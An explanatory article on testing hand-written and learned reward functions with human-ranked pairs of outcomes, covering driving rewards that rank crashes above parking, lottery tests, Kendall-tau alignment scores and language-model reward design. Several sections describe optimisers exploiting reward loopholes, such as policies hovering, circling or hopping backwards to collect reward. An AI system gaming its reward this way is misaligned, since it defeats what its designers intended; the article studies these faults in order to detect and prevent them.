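# Testing reward functions and reward models with human-ranked pairs of outcomes

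## What it means to test a reward with pairs of outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a rule called the reward function turns what happened into numbers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the software to increase those numbers. People write the reward function by hand or fit it to data, and they can get it wrong either way. One way to check it without a training run is to take two outcomes that people rank without hesitation, such as a car that stays parked and a car that crashes, and see whether the one they prefer gets the higher reward.

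### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is the rule that chooses an action in each situation. It may be a small table of moves, a neural network that steers a car, or a language model that writes an answer. One run of a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full record of the situations (states) and actions along the way. The reward function gives a number to each step of that record. Adding the numbers up gives the return of the trajectory, written G(τ), where τ stands for the trajectory:

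G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. When γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. The learning algorithm searches for a policy whose trajectories have the highest average return.

Because G is a single number, it puts all trajectories in an order, including those nobody has produced. For trajectories with the same starting state, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, rank A at least as high as B exactly when G(A) ≥ G(B). The order depends on both the reward and the discount factor, and a change in γ alone can reverse a pair. For example, suppose one trajectory's only reward is 1 on the first step and another's is 2 on the tenth. The second ranks higher when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.9 its G falls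 to about 0.77 and it ranks below the first.

Small changes to the step rewards can also change the order of outcomes in ways that are easy to miss. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist W. Bradley Knox uses a grid on which an agent should reach a goal square as fast as possible. A reward of -1 for every move works, because the return is then minus the number of moves. A reward of +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move favours detours, although it looks equivalent. If the goal is four squares away, the direct route earns 4, but a route that first steps away and back ten times earns 14, and repeating those steps raises the return without limit. Adding a constant to every step reward can also change the order. For example, adding 2 to each of the original -1s makes the longest route the best.

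### Rewards learned from human choices

For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. They then trained neural networks to produce rewards that fit these judgments. A reward function learned this way is a reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design for language as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. That number covers the whole answer, so it is equivalent to the return for a drive or a robot's movement.

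Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for B gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. For video clips, they replace r_A and r_B with each clip's summed rewards.

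Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P of the observed choice, averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the preferred answer three points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points below, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Training pairs for language tasks normally consist of two answers to the same prompt, so the loss does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. A fair test therefore compares answers to the same prompt.

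The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and researchers adjust it when it fits badly. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because human raters still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call the Bradley-Terry assumption limiting. When a language model supplies the preferences in their experiments, they use a stricter rule: the trajectory with the higher return is always preferred.

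Once people have a reward model, they can use it simply as a filter. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the top score. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies the book, points out that this leaves the language model itself unchanged. Policy-gradient training does change it. The policy produces answers or actions, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy's parameters step by step to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. With language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so that training maximises

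average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ.

### The pair test

People find it hard to give consistent scores to whole trajectories. Saying which of two is better is sometimes easy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, built a check on that difference:

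If people prefer B to A, then G(B) must be greater than G(A).

For a reward model of language, the score of each answer replaces G. The test only requires computing two returns and comparing them, so an engineer can run it before any policy exists. Muslimani and colleagues describe the common alternative, which is to train a policy on the reward and watch what it does. This takes a lot of compute and makes the result depend on one learning algorithm. An engineer who repeats the cycle may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Some researchers have instead proposed measuring the distance between a candidate reward and the true one, but this is little use to someone who is still trying to write down the true reward.

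Knox's lecture supplies a driving example that Muslimani and colleagues also use. There are three possible outcomes: the car drives safely to its destination, it stays parked, or it crashes on the way. A reward function gives these outcomes returns of 10, 0 and -50. People put the successful drive first, the parked car second and the crash last, and the reward passes all three tests:

| People prefer | To | Returns | Result |
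|---|---|---|---|
| successful drive | parked car | 10 > 0 | pass |
| parked car | crash | 0 > -50 | pass |
| successful drive | crash | 10 > -50 | pass |

The last row follows from the other two, because if one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third. Knox and colleagues found that most of the published driving rewards they could check ranked the parked car and the crash in the wrong order, even though this comparison may look too easy to be worth testing.

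If B really is better than A but the reward gives A the higher return, the reward does not order trajectories as people do, even if it passes every other test. As Knox and colleagues note, the failure does not show how severe the flaw is. The strength of the human preference gives some indication. Ranking a crash above a parked car is a more serious flaw than swapping two nearly identical good drives.

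A pass shows much less, only that the reward ranks that pair correctly. A reward could pass all three driving tests and still give a return of 500 to a car that circles a roundabout all day. The tests also don't measure the size of the gaps between returns. A reward with returns of 10, 0 and -1 would also have passed, even though its return for a crash is only slightly lower than its return for never leaving home.

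### How far the comparison with unit tests goes

The procedure resembles unit testing in software. A unit test runs one small part of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with what the programmer expects. Pair tests are similarly quick, engineers can rerun them after every change, and a failure comes with a concrete example to examine. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) describes a system that uses these tests when a language model writes and revises a reward function. Training a policy after each revision would be slow, so the system first checks whether successful trajectories it already has get higher returns than unsuccessful ones. If they do, the reward counts as "order-preserving".

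*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) borrows more directly from software testing, but it applies its pass-fail tests to behaviour. A trajectory that passes all of them counts as optimal, and the method constructs a reward that rises as trajectories get closer to that set. A pair test instead takes the trajectories as given and checks the reward.

Testing a reward function differs from testing a program because of what happens afterwards. Users supply a program's inputs, and only attackers among them look for bugs, so a bug that affects one input in a million usually stays rare. A reward function is instead used by an optimiser. Knox describes an agent that is improving its policy as one that "continually searches" for policies with a higher mean return. If the reward function gives some odd trajectory far too high a return, the search is liable to end with a policy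 that produces it, however rare that trajectory was before training.

Suppose a reward model is sound except that it scores one kind of bad answer above everything else, and the language model writes that kind of answer once in a thousand tries. A user who generates a single answer gets the bad one 0.1% of the time. With best-of-100 the chance is nearly 10%, and with best-of-1,000 it is 63%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so the increase comes entirely from searching through more answers. Policy-gradient training can raise the chance further, because each round makes high-scoring answers more common in the next.

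A reward usually contains errors that an optimiser can exploit. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and other qualities into one number, and that developers then optimise hard against that number. A reward can therefore pass every test its designers thought of and still train a bad policy. This also affects which pairs to choose, because pairs showing ordinary behaviour test the reward only on that behaviour, while the damaging errors may lie in outcomes that only an optimiser would reach.

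### Keeping test pairs out of training

Reward models learn from ranked pairs, so the data for learning a reward looks the same as the data for evaluating one. Learning uses the pairs to determine the reward, while evaluation uses them to count the mistakes of a reward that is already fixed. Knox and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, and add that a reward learned from preferences can afterwards be tested with pairs like any other.

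A test needs pairs that were not used to build the reward. The reason is especially clear in the method of Shi and Knox (2026). *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* defines a human-aligned reward function as one that adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. The return is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, such as the duration and cost of a trip. Each time a person compares two trajectories, the method discards every set of weights that would put the pair in the wrong order. The remaining weights agree with all the answers so far, so a test on those same answers would produce a perfect result however the reward ranked other trajectories. A large neural network has no such guarantee, but it can come close by memorising its training pairs.

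Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and held out about 37% (1/e) of the comparisons for each. They used the held-out pairs to decide how strongly to restrain overfitting, aiming for a loss on those pairs between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The held-out pairs were a good guard against memorising, but because they had some influence on the finished reward, they were a less independent test of it than pairs left unused until the end.

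Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separate the two stages more sharply. Their method learns from preferences over imagined trajectories, which are lists of totals (so many critical cases, so many days of strict lockdown) that no policy has produced. They test the learned reward by comparing its ranking of 500 trajectories from the environment with the true reward's ranking. They collected these trajectories at different stages of training a separate policy and used them only for this test. A reward that had merely fitted its training pairs would probably rank them poorly.

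Engineers can make the same mistake with hand-written rewards. An engineer who adjusts the crash penalty until the reward ranks every pair correctly has fitted the reward to those pairs, and will need new pairs to test it.

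## Testing hand-written reward functions: crashing versus staying parked

The comparison between a crash and a parked car comes from a survey by Knox and colleagues of 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of the papers closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended an episode, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details. In one of the ten tasks, a collision appeared to be impossible. For the other nine, they could estimate the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking place.

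Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the other six were for simulated road traffic. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers they didn't study closely, but from reading those reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

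### How a crash earns more than parking

Knox's lecture slides illustrate the problem with five steps. A car gets +1 for each of four steps of progress and then -1 for crashing, for a total of 3. A parked car gets 0 at every step. The -1 makes crashing worse than driving on, but it cancels only one of the four points the car received before the crash.

With a larger penalty, the car only has to drive further before a crash outscores parking. If each step of progress earns 1 and a crash subtracts c, a crash ranks above parking whenever it comes after more than c steps. A penalty of 100 is enough if the car crashes after 25 steps, but not if it crashes after 250. The test trajectories should therefore include trips as long as any the policy will make.

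The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has this fault. At each step it is

Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

where Δd is the progress along the route in metres, Δv the change in speed in km/h, and Δc the change in collision damage, which Knox and colleagues take to run from 0 to 1. The last two terms are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement (s) and the opposite lane (o). Suppose a car on a 1 km route crashes after 500 m at 60 km/h, wrecked and fully out of its lane. It gets 500 for progress and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for the damage, so its return is about 501. The parked car's return is 0. At these weights, wrecking the car costs as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress earns.

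Knox and colleagues made the same estimate for each reward function. Six of the nine are below. Only the last two of these rank the parked car above the crash.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own reward, 1 km route | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | -50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving at a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | -3,711.2 | 549.6 |
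| Crossing an intersection | -10.1 | -1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | -2,342 | -120 | -31.4 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print -515.71. Their formula gives about -2,342, and only that figure fits the results they derive from it.)

The failures have different causes. The target-speed task deducts 1 point for a crash, which the car earns back in a tenth of a second of good driving. The motion-planner task deducts 50 points for a collision, but it deducts the same amount for running out of time, and a stationary car also loses about 17 points a second for being below the desired speed. In that task, the return for parking contributes to the failure at least as much as the return for crashing.

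These estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. Knox and colleagues expected other reasonable assumptions to leave the rankings unchanged, which is believable because the gaps are large. In CARLA, the crash penalty would have to be 500 points larger for crashing to rank below parking. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting would not fix CARLA's ranking, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of the drive more than the rewards that came before.

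Later papers use the same form of reward. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) subtracts 200 for a collision but adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step. A car that drives straight down its lane at the desired 8 m/s gains 7.9 a step after a small constant deduction, so within 26 steps it has gained more than the 200 it would lose in a collision. A parked car loses 0.1 a step. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on a similar formula and subtracts a further 200 at each step where the time to a collision ahead falls below a threshold. This makes the penalty for crashing much larger, but speed still adds to the return at every step, so a trip that ends in a crash late enough could again rank above staying parked.

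Researchers reward speed and progress because a reward that arrives only at the destination gives a learning algorithm little to learn from. Adding hints about how to get there is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did it. The hints included penalties for changing lanes and for leaving the centre of the lane, which can discourage a driver from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The ten papers they examined closely included eight of these 13, and none of the eight explicitly separated its hints from the desired outcome.

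### Testing with lotteries

The intersection and crowd rewards pass the plain pair test, but that test compares a guaranteed crash with guaranteed safety. A real driving policy produces a mixture of good and bad trips, and training maximises the average return over that mixture. A more realistic test compares staying parked with a lottery in which the car arrives with some probability and otherwise crashes.

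In the running example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash -50. If the car arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on 10%, the average return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-50) = 4. That is above 0, so the reward function ranks this car above one that stays parked, even though hardly anyone would ride in a car that crashes that often. Muslimani and colleagues use a similar lottery to show that a reward function ranks probability distributions as well as single trajectories.

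Rather than try one lottery after another, an engineer can calculate where the ranking flips. Let A be the crash, B the parked car and C the safe arrival. At some probability p of arriving, the lottery is worth exactly as much as parking:

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

Collecting the terms in p gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

This is the indifference point, which for the running example is p = (0 + 50) / (10 + 50) = 5/6. Any policy that arrives on more than five trips in six has a higher average return than parking, so this reward would favour a car that crashes on almost one trip in six over one that stays parked. The reward still ranked all three plain pairs correctly.

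The indifference point depends on the size of the gaps between returns, unlike the result of a plain pair. With a crash at -1 instead of -50, p falls to 1/11, so a car could crash on almost ten trips in eleven and still have a higher average return than a parked car. An engineer who wants to allow one crash in a million trips must set the crash at about -10 million. The training software may not preserve such large penalties. Knox warns about algorithms that clip rewards, that is, cut them off at a fixed limit. If the limits are -1 and +1, a penalty of a million becomes -1, and with +1 for arriving and 0 for parking, the indifference point is 1/2. Engineers should therefore run the test on the rewards that the algorithm receives.

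### From probabilities to kilometres per collision

People have little feeling for p, so Knox and colleagues converted it to a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a route:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For the intersection reward, p = (-1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. With a crossing of roughly 20 metres, that is 0.11 km per collision. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, with p = 0.962 and 1.02 km per collision.

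The human benchmarks were the police-reported crash rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 and an estimate of their crash rate when drunk, which is 37 times as high. Because the law lets these teenagers drive sober but not drunk, the highest crash rate society tolerates presumably lies between the two. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed as often as the drunk teenagers would score at least as high for driving as for staying parked. Even the crowd reward would rank driving above parking for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often.

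The comparison is rough, because the human figures cover all kinds of road while the intersection task covers 20 metres of difficult driving. Counting crashes per trip avoids that problem, but the results are no more reassuring. The intersection reward scores driving above staying parked even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six, and the crowd reward does so even at one crash in 26 trips. Engineers still have no agreed number to aim for. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no standard that defines safety in a way designers of driving rewards could apply.

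### The case for light crash penalties

Some researchers deliberately keep penalties low. An algorithm crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty for crashing is large, it may learn to do nothing. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* explains that if its penalty for leaving the lane is excessive, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out.

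Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they treat it as a difficulty in learning. If a car would otherwise crash on every second trip, staying parked is best, and a good reward should rank it first. But the algorithm then gets stuck on staying parked, so they suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Unlike a permanently small penalty, both methods end with a reward that describes what people want. Whether such a penalty discourages crashes without stopping the car also depends on how well the car drives at the time.

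Their paper proposed these and left for future work a demonstration that a policy can learn to drive from a reward that passes the tests.

### Making a pair from a suspected loophole

Crashing and staying parked are obvious outcomes to compare, but some faults in a reward function appear only when a trained policy does something odd, such as driving in circles to collect reward for progress. The cause could be the reward function or poor learning. Knox and colleagues describe a way to find out by changing the trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

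One version of the reward for the racing game in their survey was v(cos α − d), where v is the speed along the track, α the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the middle of the road. Its developers reported that their cars always tried to stay in the centre and so missed the best racing line. To test this, an engineer could record a lap and make a copy that changes only one bend, where the car takes the faster line. Suppose the centred car takes the bend at 60 km/h and earns 60 a step. The car on the faster line does 75 km/h with d = 0.5, so it earns at most 37.5 a step, and for fewer steps. The better drive has the lower return, so more training would not fix the problem.

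Changing only one thing makes the result easy to interpret, because nothing else can explain the difference between the returns. It should also make the human judgment easier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let their imagined trajectories differ in at most two features for this reason, although they call this benefit speculative.

An engineer can also write the bad trajectory from scratch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the hand-written rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the human raters (two of the paper's authors) judged all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers scripted two absurd policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the trained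 policies, which showed that the reward was at fault.

### Tuning a reward by watching trained agents

Most researchers instead use trial and error, training policies on a reward and adjusting it until the behaviour looks right. All eight groups of authors who told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report that 92% of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed had used it for their most recent reward.

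The method's advantage is that a trained policy can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers because those papers' authors had already seen them and adjusted the reward. But the finished reward may suit only the algorithm and settings that the engineer used to tune it.

Booth and colleagues measured this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is fed. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. When they changed the discount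 factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Chance differences between training runs probably account for some of this, but when the researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for one reward, the total number of fed steps averaged at least 86,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and at most about 20,000 with 0.99.

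The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and finished with one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that one of their other rewards did better than their final choice when the researchers retrained agents with both. A reward counted as better if it gave four extra fed steps per episode with any one of three standard algorithms. That threshold is fairly low, so some of the 15 cases may have been due to chance. One clearly wasn't, because the participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the final one 1,031.

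The other main result, which doesn't depend on a threshold like this, is that 16 of the 30 people (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. With food and water as far apart as possible, the best policy under their reward was not the best policy for staying fed, so better training could only have brought the agent closer to the wrong policy.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit shared by 83% of participants, who rated how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and -1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible by itself.

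A pair test would have exposed the mistake without any training. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. A lucky agent walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3), eats for ten steps (10 × 1), and walks back thirsty (9 × -1), for a total of 3.7. An agent that spends the same 28 steps drinking and never eats gets 8.4 (28 × 0.3).

Language models now automate the trial and error by writing a reward as code, reading a report on the policy it trained, and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared several of these systems and found that repeated revision did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the distance shrank significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task, and grew in ten. Distance from a benchmark's reward isn't always bad, since the HumanoidBench rewards show that a benchmark's reward can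 itself be faulty.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* uses a pair test to decide whether to train on a revised reward. It compares the average reward per step, because failed attempts last longer and can accumulate more reward. But that is a fault in the reward, and averaging hides it. Suppose a robot earns 1.2 per step when it succeeds in 50 steps, and 1.0 per step when it fails by hovering near the goal for 500 steps. Success has the higher average, but its total reward is only 60, compared with 500 for hovering. Unless discounting is strong enough to reverse that order, training will favour hovering.

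People can also use pair tests while tuning a reward function. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a user study in which some participants received repeated feedback on how well their reward matched an expert's preferences. They designed better-performing rewards than participants who worked without it and reported less mental effort, although the work was still laborious.

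## Measuring the degree of agreement instead of pass or fail

Most hand-written rewards pass some pair tests and fail others. An engineer choosing between two of them, or checking whether a revision helped, needs to know how closely each one matches human rankings. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is 1 when the reward ranks every pair as a person does, and -1 when it ranks every pair in the opposite order.

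### Counting agreements and disagreements

The calculation needs two lists that cover the same pairs. In one, a person has marked which outcome of each pair is better, or that the two are equally good. The engineer makes the other by computing the returns and marking which is higher. An outcome can be a single trajectory or a lottery, whose average return then counts, and the lists can leave out pairs that the person never compared. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement between rankings that the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1945:

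score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs the two lists rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's list, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. Pairs tied in both lists don't count.

The driving example has four outcomes and six pairs once it includes the lottery with a 10% chance of a crash. The lottery's average return is 4, but Muslimani and colleagues assume a person would rather stay parked than take that risk.

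| People prefer | To | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| successful drive | parked car | 10 > 0 | agree |
| successful drive | lottery | 10 > 4 | agree |
| successful drive | crash | 10 > -50 | agree |
| parked car | lottery | 0 < 4 | disagree |
| parked car | crash | 0 > -50 | agree |
| lottery | crash | 4 > -50 | agree |

Five pairs agree, one disagrees and none are tied, so the score is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6) = 0.67. Without ties, the score is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Here the accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. A score of 0 means that the reward ranks half the pairs correctly, as coin flips would on average.

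Ties make the score harder to interpret. Suppose a reward gives 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else. The parked car and the crash both get a return of 0, so P = 4, Q = 1 and X₀ = 1, and the score is 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. If the reward had ranked the crash above the parked car, the score would have been 0.33, so failing to distinguish two outcomes lowers the score less than ranking them backwards.

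When the person calls a pair equal, even a good reward loses points, because it rarely gives two outcomes identical returns. If the person in the driving example had no preference between the parked car and the lottery, the original reward would agree with them on the other five pairs but score only 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.91.

### What an average can hide

The one wrong pair in the driving example would put a dangerous car on the road, but it counts the same as any other pair. With more pairs, its effect on the score shrinks. Take ten completed trips of varying quality, a parked car and a crash, which make 66 pairs. A reward that misorders only the parked car and the crash scores (65 − 1)/66 = 0.97. The reward published with CARLA could do this, since it ranks a crash halfway through a trip above a parked car but below a safe arrival. A reward that orders the parked car and the crash correctly but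 swaps two pairs of nearly identical good trips scores 0.94, so an engineer who chooses the higher score would get the worse reward.

Collecting more trajectories does not help with this problem. Suppose a reward orders all trajectories correctly except for one loophole, a worthless trajectory that it ranks first and people rank last. With 12 trajectories, the reward gets 11 of the 66 pairs wrong and scores 0.67. With 1,200, it gets 1,199 of the 719,400 pairs wrong and scores 0.997, but an optimiser that finds the loophole will still exploit it. Engineers should therefore look at the failed pairs as well as the score, and can choose some pairs that a reward must get right whatever its score.

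### Rescaling, shaping and the starting state

Some changes to a reward do not affect which policy is best, and a useful score should stay the same under them. Muslimani and colleagues prove that their score does so for two common changes of this kind, assuming that trajectories never end.

Rescaling multiplies every step reward by a positive number α and adds a constant β. Over an endless trajectory with discount factor γ, the return G becomes αG + β/(1 − γ), so the order of returns stays the same. When episodes end at different times, multiplying by α still preserves the order, but adding β can change it because a longer episode includes β more times. Adding 2 to each step reward therefore made the longest route the best in Knox's grid example.

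Potential-based shaping is a way of adding hints that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole trajectory that starts in s₀, the extras add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

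The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next. The terms for every later state cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), so the shaped return is G(τ) − Φ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from a trajectory's return, so it cannot change the order of two trajectories that start in the same state, but it can if they start in different states. Suppose A has a return of 10 and starts in a state with potential 5, while B has a return of 8 and starts in a state with potential 0. After shaping, A has a return of 5 and B still has 8. This does no harm in training, because the policy does not affect the starting state, but in a test it would turn a correct pair into a failed one. Test pairs should therefore share a starting state or, for lotteries, the same probabilities of starting in each state.

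When episodes end, the cancellation leaves over the potential of the last state, so engineers have to set that potential to 0. The driving rewards show why. Let Φ be the number of metres covered and γ = 1, so that the extra at each step is the progress the car makes. A car that crashes after 500 m has collected 500, but the drop to a potential of 0 at the end takes all 500 back, which leaves it level with a parked car. CARLA's reward also pays for progress, but never takes it back. (A car that arrives loses its progress too, so the reward needs a separate term for arriving.)

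### Evidence from the Hungry Thirsty grid

Ranking many trajectories is tedious, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how few are enough in the Hungry Thirsty grid world. They scored 54 reward functions on a random set of 12 trajectories and compared the resulting order of the reward functions with the order from a set of 1,200. Over 50 such draws, the correlation between the two orders averaged 0.83, which means that roughly nine in ten pairs of reward functions were in the same order both times. The correlation varied a good deal from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. A person who sorts 12 trajectories efficiently needs only about 30 comparisons, rather than one for each of the 66 pairs.

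The trajectories came in equal numbers from poor, middling and good agents. But all of these agents had trained on the task's true score. None had learned to exploit a faulty reward, so the experiment doesn't show that 12 trajectories would expose a loophole.

Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose which of two reward functions for the same grid better fitted a domain expert's preferences. Participants saw how the expert had supposedly ranked 12 trajectories. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better, averaged over three algorithms and many settings. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each reward's score, and 95% when they saw the score and a plot of the two rankings. They rated the mental workload at about 2 on a seven-point scale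 with the score and 3.2 without it. They also took about half as long on average with the score, but that difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time needed to produce a ranking. Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best. Two disliked the score by itself because they found it too aggregated.

The improvement is large, but the conditions favoured the score. The "expert" was the task's own metric, which also decided which trained agents were better, so the ranking had none of the mistakes a person would make. Most of the choices were also easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on one reward were fed for about 30 to 52 of the 200 steps, while agents trained on the other were fed for only one or two. The study shows that the score helps people avoid rewards that don't work at all, but it provides little evidence about whether the score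 helps them choose between two decent ones.

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse for that finer choice. They rank whole policies instead. Their method starts with a policy that imitates the trajectories people rejected, moves it in small steps towards the expert behaviour in the preferred ones, and checks whether each new policy has a higher average return than the last under the candidate reward. In their experiments on a grid world and a continuous control task, this separated good rewards from worse ones more accurately than existing measures. But the proof that each step is an improvement assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single policy optimal under the true reward. Ordinary human preferences rarely fit that assumption, because the better of two clips may still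 be bad.

### Filtering rewards written by language models

CARD, the system from *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, screens revised rewards with a pair test called Trajectory Preference Evaluation. In its exact form, which uses each trajectory's average discounted reward per step, a reward is order-preserving if

lowest average among successful trajectories > highest average among failed ones

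This condition is strict, since with ten successes and ten failures the reward has to get all 100 pairs right. In practice, CARD requires only that the share of correct pairs exceed a threshold. If a revised reward falls short, CARD skips the training run and sends the language model that share and the details of two trajectories so it can try again. CARD trains on the first reward without this check because there are no trajectories to check it on yet.

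On ten of 12 simulated robot manipulation tasks, policies trained on CARD's rewards did as well as or better than those trained on expert-written rewards, and on three they did clearly better. These results are for the whole system, which also sends reports from training to the language model. The check uses trajectories from policies trained on earlier versions of the reward, so if a revision opens a new loophole, the check will miss it unless one of those policies happened to behave in the way the loophole rewards.

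*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as the filter instead. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions for a racing game, and the system trained agents only on the five with the highest scores. A model that can interpret video produced the rankings by comparing the agents trained in previous rounds. It agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, almost as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%).

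All ten final agents kept collisions and time off the track within set limits, and three of them beat GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined by hand. But the filter probably contributed little. When Ma and colleagues later tested it on all 400 preferences from their runs, its score needed about 100 preferences to predict clearly better than chance which of two rewards would produce the preferred agent. Each round added ten preferences, so the filter had only 30 in the fourth and last round. The advantage over a system that writes and trains on one reward per round more likely came from training five agents and keeping the best.

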